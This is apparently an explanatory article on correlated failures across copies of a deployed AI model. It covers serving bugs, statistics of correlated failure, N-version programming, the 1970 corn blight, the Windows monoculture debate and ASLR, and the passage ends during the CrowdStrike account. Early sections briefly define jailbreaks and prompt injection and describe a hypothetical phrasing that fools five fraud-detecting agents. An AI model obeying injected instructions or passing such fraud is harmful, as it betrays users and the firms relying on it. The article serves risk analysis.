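# Monoculture among deployed AI model copies: shared failures and fleet-wide correction

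## What the copies of a deployed model share

In computing, a monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one cause can harm most of them. Security researchers borrowed the word from farming, where it means planting one crop over a wide area. The worry in both fields is correlated failure, in which members of the population fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

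Deployed AI models are an extreme case of monoculture. A company trains one model and then runs it for millions of people at once. The same set of numbers produces the answers every user gets, so a flaw in those numbers is present in every copy. A developer who finds the flaw in one conversation has therefore learned something about all the others, and can often fix every copy with one change. Both the harm from this uniformity and the scope for repair depend on what exactly the copies share.

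### From one file to a fleet

Training a large language model produces its weights, hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Once training ends, the weights are a file that an operator can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same file, and that the file never changed. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the reply on his blog.

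A large model does not fit on one processor, so the operator splits it across a group of them. Engineers call each loaded set of weights a serving instance, and each instance works on many requests at a time. *PackServe* (2026), a paper on scheduling these requests, describes a model of about 700 billion weights running on more than 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs). When the operator packed requests more tightly, the average number of serving instances fell by 34.7%, and each handled 2.3 times as many requests at once. Users waited longer for the first word of an answer, but the model was the same. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to how many requests a model is handling.

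The relevant unit for monoculture is the copy, meaning one running use of a model with its own conversation, tools and task. (Many writers also call this an instance, which is easily confused with the engineers' term.) A copy is not tied to one serving instance. The weights retain nothing between messages, so the software sends the conversation so far with each new message, and any serving instance with the right weights can continue it. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one commercial platform, which ran 875,921 serving instances over the year. The paper describes a tradeoff in routing requests. Sending related requests to the same serving instance saves computation, because the instance can reuse its work on their shared text, but it leaves some instances overloaded while others sit idle. Operators therefore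 spread requests out, so two messages in one chat may well run on different hardware.

A fleet is all the running copies of one model version, though the word can also cover all of one developer's models. Products with different names can run on the same fleet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Nearly all of them relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A firm that buys agents from two vendors for redundancy may therefore get agents that run on the same weights.

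### The layers of a deployment

Several other layers lie between the weights and the answer on a user's screen. Serving software loads the weights onto processors and distributes requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate models, screen inputs or outputs and can block them. The company that offers the product places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. A harness, the software around the model, manages its context, memory and tools, such as a web browser or a customer database. The last layer is the conversation itself, including any documents the user or a tool has put into it.

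Attackers also target these layers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them.

| Layer | Who shares it | Fault it can spread | Correction it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy of the version, in every product | False belief, bad habit, weakness to a jailbreak | New version, or withdrawal of the old one |
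| Serving software and hardware | Copies on one platform or type of server | Garbled or degraded answers, outages | Code fix, rerouting of traffic |
| Safety classifiers | Usually all traffic through one service | A gap that admits an attack, or false alarms that block harmless requests | Retuned classifier, with the weights untouched |
| System prompt | All users of one product | Badly chosen instruction | Edit to a few lines of text |
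| Harness | All users of one release of the software | Lost memory, mishandled tools | Software update |
| Tools and permissions | Copies with the same connection or access | Poisoned content, excessive access | Disconnection, narrower permissions |
| Conversation | One copy, unless its output travels | Local error, injected instruction | Fresh start for that copy only |

The weights are the most widely shared layer and the slowest to repair, since a real fix usually requires more training. In the meantime, developers often cover a flaw with a classifier or a line in the system prompt. Some customers use version pinning, staying on a fixed model version while the developer releases newer ones, so they keep the old flaws along with the old behaviour.

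Clinton replied in 2024 that Anthropic could see no place where drift might occur. In the summer of 2025 it occurred in the serving layer, although the models' weights remained sound. By then Anthropic ran Claude on processors from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and held them to what it called "strict equivalence standards". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. A wrong setting on the servers with Google's chips corrupted some answers from three models, and a compiler bug affected a fourth for almost two weeks.

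The damage was also uneven. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the same routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and under 0.0004% on Google's. Differences in how the model was served spared most customers, but they also made the problem harder to diagnose, because different users reported different symptoms at different rates. Anthropic had mitigations in place for all three bugs by September 12, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

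Copies share faults in the harness and the system prompt only when they run in the same product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Users could switch it back, but most didn't, so the lower setting became common across the fleet. Another change, on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The last change, on April 16, added a system prompt line that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

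Customers who reached the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) noticed none of this. Yet the 3% drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, because they ran under the same prompt. One set of weights serves many products, and a product can use the same prompt with several sets of weights. Finding out how far a fault has spread therefore requires first identifying which layer it is in.

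Two of the repairs were rollbacks, in which a developer returns a fleet to an earlier version or setting. Anthropic also promised more gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model somewhat less intelligent. In a gradual rollout, the developer applies a change to a small share of traffic and expands it if nothing goes wrong, which deliberately makes the fleet slightly less uniform for a while.

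Tools and permissions determine how much harm a shared flaw can do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), training, system prompts and classifiers shape what a model tends to do, while the environment limits what it can do. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. In Claude Code, it works on the user's own machine, with access to files and a command line. The same bad tendency could waste a few minutes in the chat product but delete someone's work in Claude Code. Tools also let outsiders change many copies at once, since the provider of a remote tool can alter it after a customer has approved it.

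### Why identical copies give different answers

A chatbot asked the same question twice will probably give two different answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random. The operator can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even at that setting, the copies do not all give the same answer.

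Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a server's load can affect a model's output. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and this can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks.

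The company's researchers asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

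Both birthplaces are correct, and hardware typically introduces differences of this kind. Context matters far more. One copy may be working on a contract and another on a half-finished program, with different instructions and permissions. But the copies share a disposition, meaning that given the same input, they have very nearly the same probability of giving each possible response. If a model makes some error in one of every hundred answers to a certain kind of question, the copies will not all make it at the same time. Over a million such questions, the fleet will make the error about ten thousand times, scattered among users who each see what looks like an isolated slip.

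### Copies, relatives and rivals

Two systems can also be alike without having the same weights. Some are relatives, meaning that they descend from a common model. A developer may create one by fine-tuning, which means training existing weights further on narrower data, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Relatives are common, partly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, individual users had privately deployed 5,252 of the 9,174 models, including fine-tuned variants. Rival models come from separate training runs, usually at different companies, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

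Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, rate the risk of "monoculture collapse" as highest when all the agents in a system use the same base model. They call this the status quo, since making agents different takes resources and gives up the convenience of a standard. In their hypothetical example, a bank detects fraud with five specialised agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misreads, all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree. The agents' different roles can make their judgments look independent even though they share the base model's weaknesses. Switching to competing models would only partly help, they argue, because those models still have similar architectures, overlapping training data such as the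 Common Crawl web archive, and similar training methods.

Shared correction declines much faster along this scale than shared weakness does. A developer can fix every copy it serves by replacing the version's weights. That replacement doesn't fix a related model, whose weights are a separate file, possibly on somebody else's computer. The developer of a rival model has to find and fix the problem separately. Copies of one version are the central case for AI monoculture because they share both weaknesses and fixes most fully.

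### Embrace it or run from it

Software security specialists faced this dilemma two decades ago. Dan Geer, who had co-written a 2003 report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows, saw "exactly two paths" in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005). An organisation can embrace monoculture, because when everything is alike it can manage risk in a strongly consistent way, or it can run from monoculture "in the name of survivability". Geer thought the case for diversity was as valid as ever, but saw no great rush to act on it except among specialists. He estimated that about 30% of the laptops at security conferences ran Mac OS X and another 35% ran Linux.

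Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to AI. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is so expensive that many deployed instances have similar or identical learned components. They call this property foundationality and say it may be "both a blessing and a curse". The curse is the one Geer described, that similar agents fail together, as when one jailbreak works on several models. The blessing they have in mind is that similar agents might find it easier to cooperate, not that they can be repaired centrally. As a remedy they suggest making agents more diverse, but they leave open whether giving each one a different personality or set of ethical principles in its prompt would be enough if the weights stay uniform.

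In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) begin with the same economic argument. Only well-resourced companies can build the most advanced models, so a small number of similar models will probably power many agents, although they note that newcomers had recently produced strong models more cheaply. They picture each such model as a heavily connected node in a network, whose weaknesses and biases pass to everything that depends on it. Their proposed protections draw on both of the options Geer presented as alternatives. They recommend diversifying the models, which moves away from monoculture. They also recommend monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and deploying updates gradually, which are both much easier for a developer that can see and change a uniform fleet from one place.

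## How correlation changes the odds of failure

Correlation between copies changes how much the number of failures varies from day to day, but not the average. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, then on average 1% of the fleet fails per day, however large the fleet is. In a large fleet of independent copies, very nearly 1% fail every day. If the copies always fail together, the whole fleet fails on about 1 day in 100 and works on the rest.

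### A spread that more copies cannot remove

Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, r. It is 0 when one copy's failure gives no information about whether another will fail, and 1 when the two always fail or work together. Suppose that N copies each fail with probability p, and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of the share that fails (its average squared distance from the mean) is then

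p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/N]

Each copy counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it works, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is its probability of failure. The variance of the total is the sum of N such terms, plus r × p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, where r is the correlation between any two copies. A fleet of 10,000 has 10,000 single terms but almost 100 million pair terms, so even a weak correlation soon accounts for most of the variance. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of copies that fail, which is p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/N]. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, so adding copies cannot bring the variance below r × p(1 − p).

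The table applies the formula to 10,000 copies that each have a 1% chance of failing. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical distance from the 1% average.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the failing share | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 percentage point | 99 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 percentage points | 10 |
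| 1 | 10 percentage points | 1 |

For N copies whose failures have correlation r, the effective number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), the number of independent copies whose failing share would vary just as much. At a correlation of 0.1, a fleet of 10,000 has an effective number of about ten, and so does a fleet of a million, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from interviewing a hundred people in one village than a hundred people from all over the country. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish and uses it to show that nine language models acting as judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only if every member's errors are equally variable. Copies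 of one model fit that condition better than a mixed panel does.

Two fleets can have the same average failure rate and the same correlation between failures, yet have very different worst days. In one hypothetical fleet, every copy fails on one day in 1,000, and about 0.9% fail on each of the other days. In another, 11% of the copies fail on one day in 11, and none fail on the other days. Both have an average failure rate of 1% and a correlation of about 0.1. Spare capacity of about 12% would cover the partial failures in either fleet, but no amount would help on the day when every copy in the first fleet fails.

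Scattered errors from random word choice leave r close to zero. Correlation comes from anything that changes for the whole fleet at once, such as a bad update or a newly discovered jailbreak. It also comes from not knowing for sure whether a new version has a disabling flaw, because if one copy has the flaw, they all do.

### One model or two

Suppose one model serves an entire market and has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that disables it. Alternatively, two models could each serve half the market, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw each year.

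| | One model | Two independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the market lost per year | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that at least part of the market fails | 1% | 1.99% |
| Chance that the whole market fails | 1% | 0.01% |

Using two models leads to about twice as many bad years, but nearly all of them are half as bad. If the harm is proportional to the number of customers who lose service, the two arrangements cause the same harm on average.

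Using different models is riskier than using copies of one model when a single failure does all the damage. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one model that will provide them. A company that gives the same secret file to two models loses the secret if either model leaks it. For these weakest-link harms, adding a second, equally fallible model almost doubles the risk.

Other harms grow faster than the number of copies that fail. When half the market fails, customers may be able to switch to the other half or borrow staff from firms still working, but they can do neither when everything fails. If harm rises with the square of the share that fails, losing half the market does a quarter of the damage of losing all of it. The average yearly harm with two models is then about half what it is with one.

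An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim, expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about ten, so reserves for 130 claims will cover almost any year. If the correlation between any two customers' claims is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315, and a bad year can bring many hundreds of claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) warns that the failure of one AI model could cause thousands of losses among unrelated policyholders, which would defeat the usual pooling of risk. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure upstream.

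US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. Correlation is only part of the reason for these exclusions. CSIS thinks a more basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or how well the customers control them.

The benefit of a second model also depends heavily on the two models failing independently. If their flaws have a correlation of just 0.1, the chance that both fail in the same year rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, which is eleven times as high but still far below the 1% for a single model. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even among customers of different providers.

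Experience is unlikely to settle how independent two models are. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10,000 years, so a decade without a joint failure would be very weak evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli likewise argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

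### Copies that check one another

Correlation also matters when several systems do the same job so that one can catch another's mistakes. Suppose three checkers are each wrong in 10% of cases and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 2.7% of cases (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If the checkers are identical, they make the same mistakes and the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the second and third add cost without reducing errors.

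Identical checkers may also add false confidence. If each checker is wrong one time in ten on a yes-or-no question, a unanimous verdict from three independent checkers is wrong about once in 730 times. Three identical checkers always agree, so their unanimous verdict is still wrong one time in ten. This is why the five fraud detectors in Reid and colleagues' imaginary bank could approve a theft with high confidence.

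The benefit of majority voting among three copies of one model depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. If the model has a 10% chance of error on every case and the copies err independently, voting reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If it always gets the same 10% of cases wrong, voting changes nothing. Both models would score 90% on an ordinary accuracy test, but running each case several times would tell them apart.

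### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having different people write the same program. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams work separately from one specification, the finished programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The Airbus A310 used a two-program version to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the outputs differed too much. This comparison can detect an error in one program, but not the same error in both.

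*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the accepted programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

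Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

Programs from the two universities also failed together, so bad habits learned at the same university may not fully explain the shared failures. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, handled the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake.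 They limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not reject N-version programming, but argued that it might be less reliable than calculations based on independence had predicted.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly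 the same inputs.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs in a million, while the average group of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 and the worst group on 419, because voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

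### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how independently written programs can fail together. They measured the difficulty of an input as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. The average difficulty over all inputs is the chance that a single program fails. Two programs chosen at random both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail equals the square of the single-program chance plus the variance of the difficulty, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

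Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. That extra percentage point amounts to a correlation of 0.04, which is enough to give 10,000 such coins an effective number of only 25.

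Small correlations reduce the benefit of redundancy even more when people rely on it for very high reliability. In one hypothetical example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. In the model, reaching that rate takes 17 programs, even though the correlation between any two is only about 0.03.

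When more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and a larger vote is wrong even more often. Even a very large vote therefore fails at least as often as it receives inputs that most programmers get wrong.

The same reasoning applies to copies of one model, where the difficulty of an input is the chance that a copy gets it wrong. Programmers differ in their training and habits, so one may fail on an input that another handles correctly. Copies of a model share both, so on many inputs nearly all of them will be right or nearly all will be wrong. Difficulty therefore varies more between inputs for copies than for programmers, and the copies' failures should be more strongly correlated than those of Knight and Leveson's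 students.

### When one failure causes the next

Correlation leaves the average loss unchanged only if each member's chance of failing stays the same. If failures spread from one member to another, the average rises too. Geer's 2005 essay on software monoculture gives a simple example of a firm with 5,000 computers, each with a small chance, x, of catching an infection from outside over the whole period of the threat. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − x)^5000, which falls to 50% when x is about 1 in 7,200. For a firm with 100,000 computers, it falls to 50% when x is about 1 in 144,000.

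Geer took these as the risks at which a firm has even odds of losing everything. This assumes that once an infection gets in, it spreads through the whole firm, which security specialists called having a "soft chewy interior". At a risk of 1 in 7,200 per computer, a firm with 5,000 computers would have an average of 2,500 infected under this assumption, compared with 0.7 if infections didn't spread. Real firms can have internal barriers, and an infection keeps growing only if each infected machine infects more than one other, so the estimate is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

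Splitting the firm's computers between two platforms would change this calculation more than splitting changed the comparison between two models. Suppose each platform runs on 2,500 computers, each computer's risk of infection from outside stays at 1 in 7,200, and infections can't cross between platforms. The chance that at least one platform is infected is still 50%, but the chance that both are is only about 9%, and the average number of infected computers drops from 2,500 to about 1,460.

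## Earlier uniform populations: crops and operating systems

Diseases spread through a field much as infections spread through Geer's imaginary firm. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop because most of the country's corn shared a weakness that seed companies had accidentally bred into it. The companies then removed the weakness by changing the seed.

### The corn blight of 1970

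Most American farmers plant hybrid corn, which grows from a cross between two parent lines. A corn plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers lower down, so it easily fertilises itself. To make sure the two lines crossed, seed companies used to hire large crews every summer to pull the tassels off the mother plants by hand.

In the 1950s breeders started using a trait from Texas that made this work unnecessary. Plants with "T cytoplasm" produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it only from its mother. The father line supplied a gene that restored fertility in the next generation, so the farmer's crop still set grain. By 1970 about 85% of US hybrid corn carried T cytoplasm.

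More than 70% of American farmers were growing varieties with the same cytoplasm, but these many varieties differed in most of their genes and suited different soils and seasons. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) mistakenly describes them as a single variety. A farmer who bought from two seed companies as a precaution would probably have got the same cytoplasm from both.

Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the United States. In 1961 researchers in the Philippines reported that corn with T cytoplasm was unusually vulnerable to it, but American breeders did not see this vulnerability with local strains of the fungus. Then a new strain appeared, race T, which makes a toxin that is especially damaging to T-cytoplasm plants. *The Texas Cytoplasm of Maize* (Levings, 1990) traces the damage to an unusual gene in the plants' mitochondria, which supply the cell with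 energy. The gene produces a protein in the inner mitochondrial membrane, and the membrane leaks when the toxin interacts with this protein. The same gene is associated with pollen failure, the trait that saved labour, so breeders could not keep that trait and remove the weakness.

The Race T fungus appeared in some Midwestern fields in 1969. By early 1970 it was in southern Florida. The season was warm and wet, and wind carried the spores north through the Gulf states and into the Corn Belt by midsummer. Some southern farmers lost whole fields. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the national average corn yield fell from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970. Although 85% of the crop was vulnerable, only about 15% of the harvest was lost, because vulnerable plants become badly diseased only if spores reach them and their leaves are damp, and many northern fields got the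 fungus late or had drier weather.

Farmers could do little for the corn already in the ground, so the repair had to come through the next year's seed. The companies still had versions of their parent lines with normal cytoplasm, so they went back to pulling tassels and grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places such as Hawaii and Latin America. There still wasn't enough normal seed for 1971, so many farmers planted blends of normal and T seed, and some had to plant T seed alone. But the weather was less favourable to the fungus that year, and the average yield recovered to 88.1 bushels. By 1972 normal seed was plentiful.

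This was a central correction, close to a rollback. A fairly small number of companies changed what they sold, and farms across the country followed at the next planting. It worked because the companies had kept the older lines. Nearly all of the crop moved to normal cytoplasm together, so the correction did not depend on making the crop more diverse.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Farmers can also limit a disease by mixing varieties in one field. *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) describes the best-known large test, which the researchers ran with farmers and local officials in Yunnan province, China. The disease was rice blast, which is also caused by a fungus. Farmers in Yunnan grew sticky rice, which sells for a high price but is very vulnerable to blast, and hybrid rice, which is more resistant. In the trial, they planted single rows of sticky rice between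 groups of rows of hybrid rice.

Earlier tests of mixtures had mostly used small plots, where spores blow in from neighbouring fields. In Yunnan the researchers persuaded farmers to plant mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten townships in 1999, covering more than 3,000 hectares in the second year. They kept some single-variety plots for comparison. Blast on the sticky varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures than when the same varieties grew alone, and their grain yield was 89% higher. Farmers had stopped spraying fungicide by the end of the two years.

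The hybrid rice, which had little blast to begin with, gained much less. Even so, the researchers estimated that it would take 1.18 hectares of separate fields to match the harvest of both kinds from one mixed hectare. Mixing may have reduced disease more than they measured, because the comparison plots stood among mixed fields and probably received fewer spores than they would have in a district full of sticky rice.

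Much of the benefit came from the distance between vulnerable plants. A spore that leaves one usually lands on a resistant plant, where it does little harm. The sticky rice was also taller than the hybrids, so in a mixture its heads stood in drier air, which is less favourable to the fungus. Both effects slow the spread of disease between plants, but they would not have helped against something that reached every plant directly from one source, such as a bad batch of fertiliser. The vulnerable variety was also a small minority of the crop, which is a much stronger measure than splitting a population in half.

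### The argument over Windows

Security researchers soon asked whether computers should be more varied, like crops in a mixed field. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed giving each copy of a program small random differences that preserve its intended behaviour but make an attacker's assumptions about it unreliable. To demonstrate this, they changed a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it reserved a random amount of extra memory around a program's working data. A simple attack that relied on the exact position of that data stopped working.

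*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called for a more disruptive kind of diversity. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and the report urged governments to help break that dominance through regulation and their own purchasing. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report, though the report and the association both said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

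Their central argument is that redundancy and diversity, which people often confuse, protect against different failures. Redundancy, or having spares, works well against random faults. It does little against what they call cascade failure, in which each captured machine attacks others, because spares with the same flaw fall to the same attack. Only using different kinds of system limits the damage then. In a companion article, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), Geer added that a monoculture in farming needs more and more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance to survive. Geer thought the hidden subsidy for computers was the labour of their administrators.

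In a short reply printed alongside, *Diversity has a cost*, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft argued that companies standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain. A company with several platforms would also have to develop its own applications for each one. Airlines likewise don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one type. Aucsmith also used the biological comparison to support standardisation. Living things vary in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry, just as computers have different firewalls and antivirus programs around standard interfaces.

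In 2010, Bruce Schneier, who had co-written *CyberInsecurity*, argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that monocultures were still dangerous but that the original argument had three flaws. First, computers that run the same operating system are less alike than cloned potatoes, because they have different firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm, for example, infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less skilled staff look after. Third, a company can afford only a little diversity, and "two is little better than one", whereas wild and traditional crops get their resilience from hundreds of varieties. A company with two operating systems may even be less secure, because an attacker can get in through whichever is weaker.

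That last point holds for weakest-link harms. A second system is worth much more against independent accidental flaws than Schneier allowed. Its value against worms depends on how fast they spread. Suppose each infected computer in a uniform population infects 1.5 others on average. If half the computers run a system the worm can't attack, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. But if each infected computer infects 20 others, the same split only lowers the average to 10, and stopping the worm would take more than 20 equally common systems.

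In January 2003, a worm called Slammer attacked a Microsoft database program. Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted at least 75,000 infected machines. These were a tiny share of the computers then on the internet, but the worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes because it could try new addresses so quickly. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. A program can therefore be uncommon and still fail almost everywhere at once, which favours Schneier's view that a company should focus on defending and patching the software it has.

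Security concerns did not lead the market to diversify. Rosenzweig reported in 2021 that Microsoft supplied about 85% of the US government's office productivity software, and argued that agencies with national security duties should buy from more than one provider. Rosenzweig's consulting firm had clients with an interest in the matter. For most other organisations, Rosenzweig thought the convenience of a single provider could be worth the risk.

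Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed a way to avoid choosing between uniformity and diversity. A monoculture helps against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can work out one good configuration and copy it everywhere. Attackers will then look for errors in the program itself, where uniformity does hurt. Against those attacks, Birman and Schneider recommended automated diversity, similar to that of Forrest and colleagues. Everyone runs the same software, but the computer varies the software's internal details. Their approach still leaves systems open to attacks that exploit misplaced trust, in which a system accepts something from a party it shouldn't believe.

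### The same program at different addresses

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is the most successful example of this combination. The PaX project released it for Linux in 2001, and all major operating systems now use it.

A running program keeps its data in memory, along with the addresses of the instructions it should carry out next. Some bugs let an attacker overwrite one of these addresses by sending more data than the program has made room for. The attacker can then direct the program to other instructions, but has to know where they are. Without randomisation, they are at the same address on every machine that runs the same version, so an attack developed on one machine works on all of them. With address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the operating system loads parts of the program at random addresses, so the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

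Suppose there are 65,536 possible positions, as there were for some parts of a program on older 32-bit systems. An attacker who makes one guess on each of a million machines will take over about 15 of them. Before randomisation, the same attack would have taken over all of them. Users notice no difference in how the program behaves, and the vendor still distributes one file and can fix the underlying bug everywhere with one patch.

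Even with this protection, the attacker can cause a large outage, because most of the other 999,985 programs in the example crash. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham and colleagues broke into a randomised Apache web server in 216 seconds on average. They could keep guessing because Apache replaced crashed processes with new ones that had the same layout. Modern 64-bit systems have far more possible positions, but a second bug that reveals a single address can expose the layout. Randomisation also does nothing about flaws that don't involve addresses, such as a program accepting the wrong password.

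### CrowdStrike and the faulty update

Patches and other updates need a channel that reaches every machine, and a mistake can spread through the same channel. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly inside the core of Windows so that it can watch everything else. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Much more often, it sent out smaller files with instructions for spotting new kinds of attack, and these went to all customers at once.

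At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these smaller files, Channel File 291, to detect misuse of a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that had been present since February. The definition for this type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The new file required a specific match in that field, so Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there. Because Falcon ran inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

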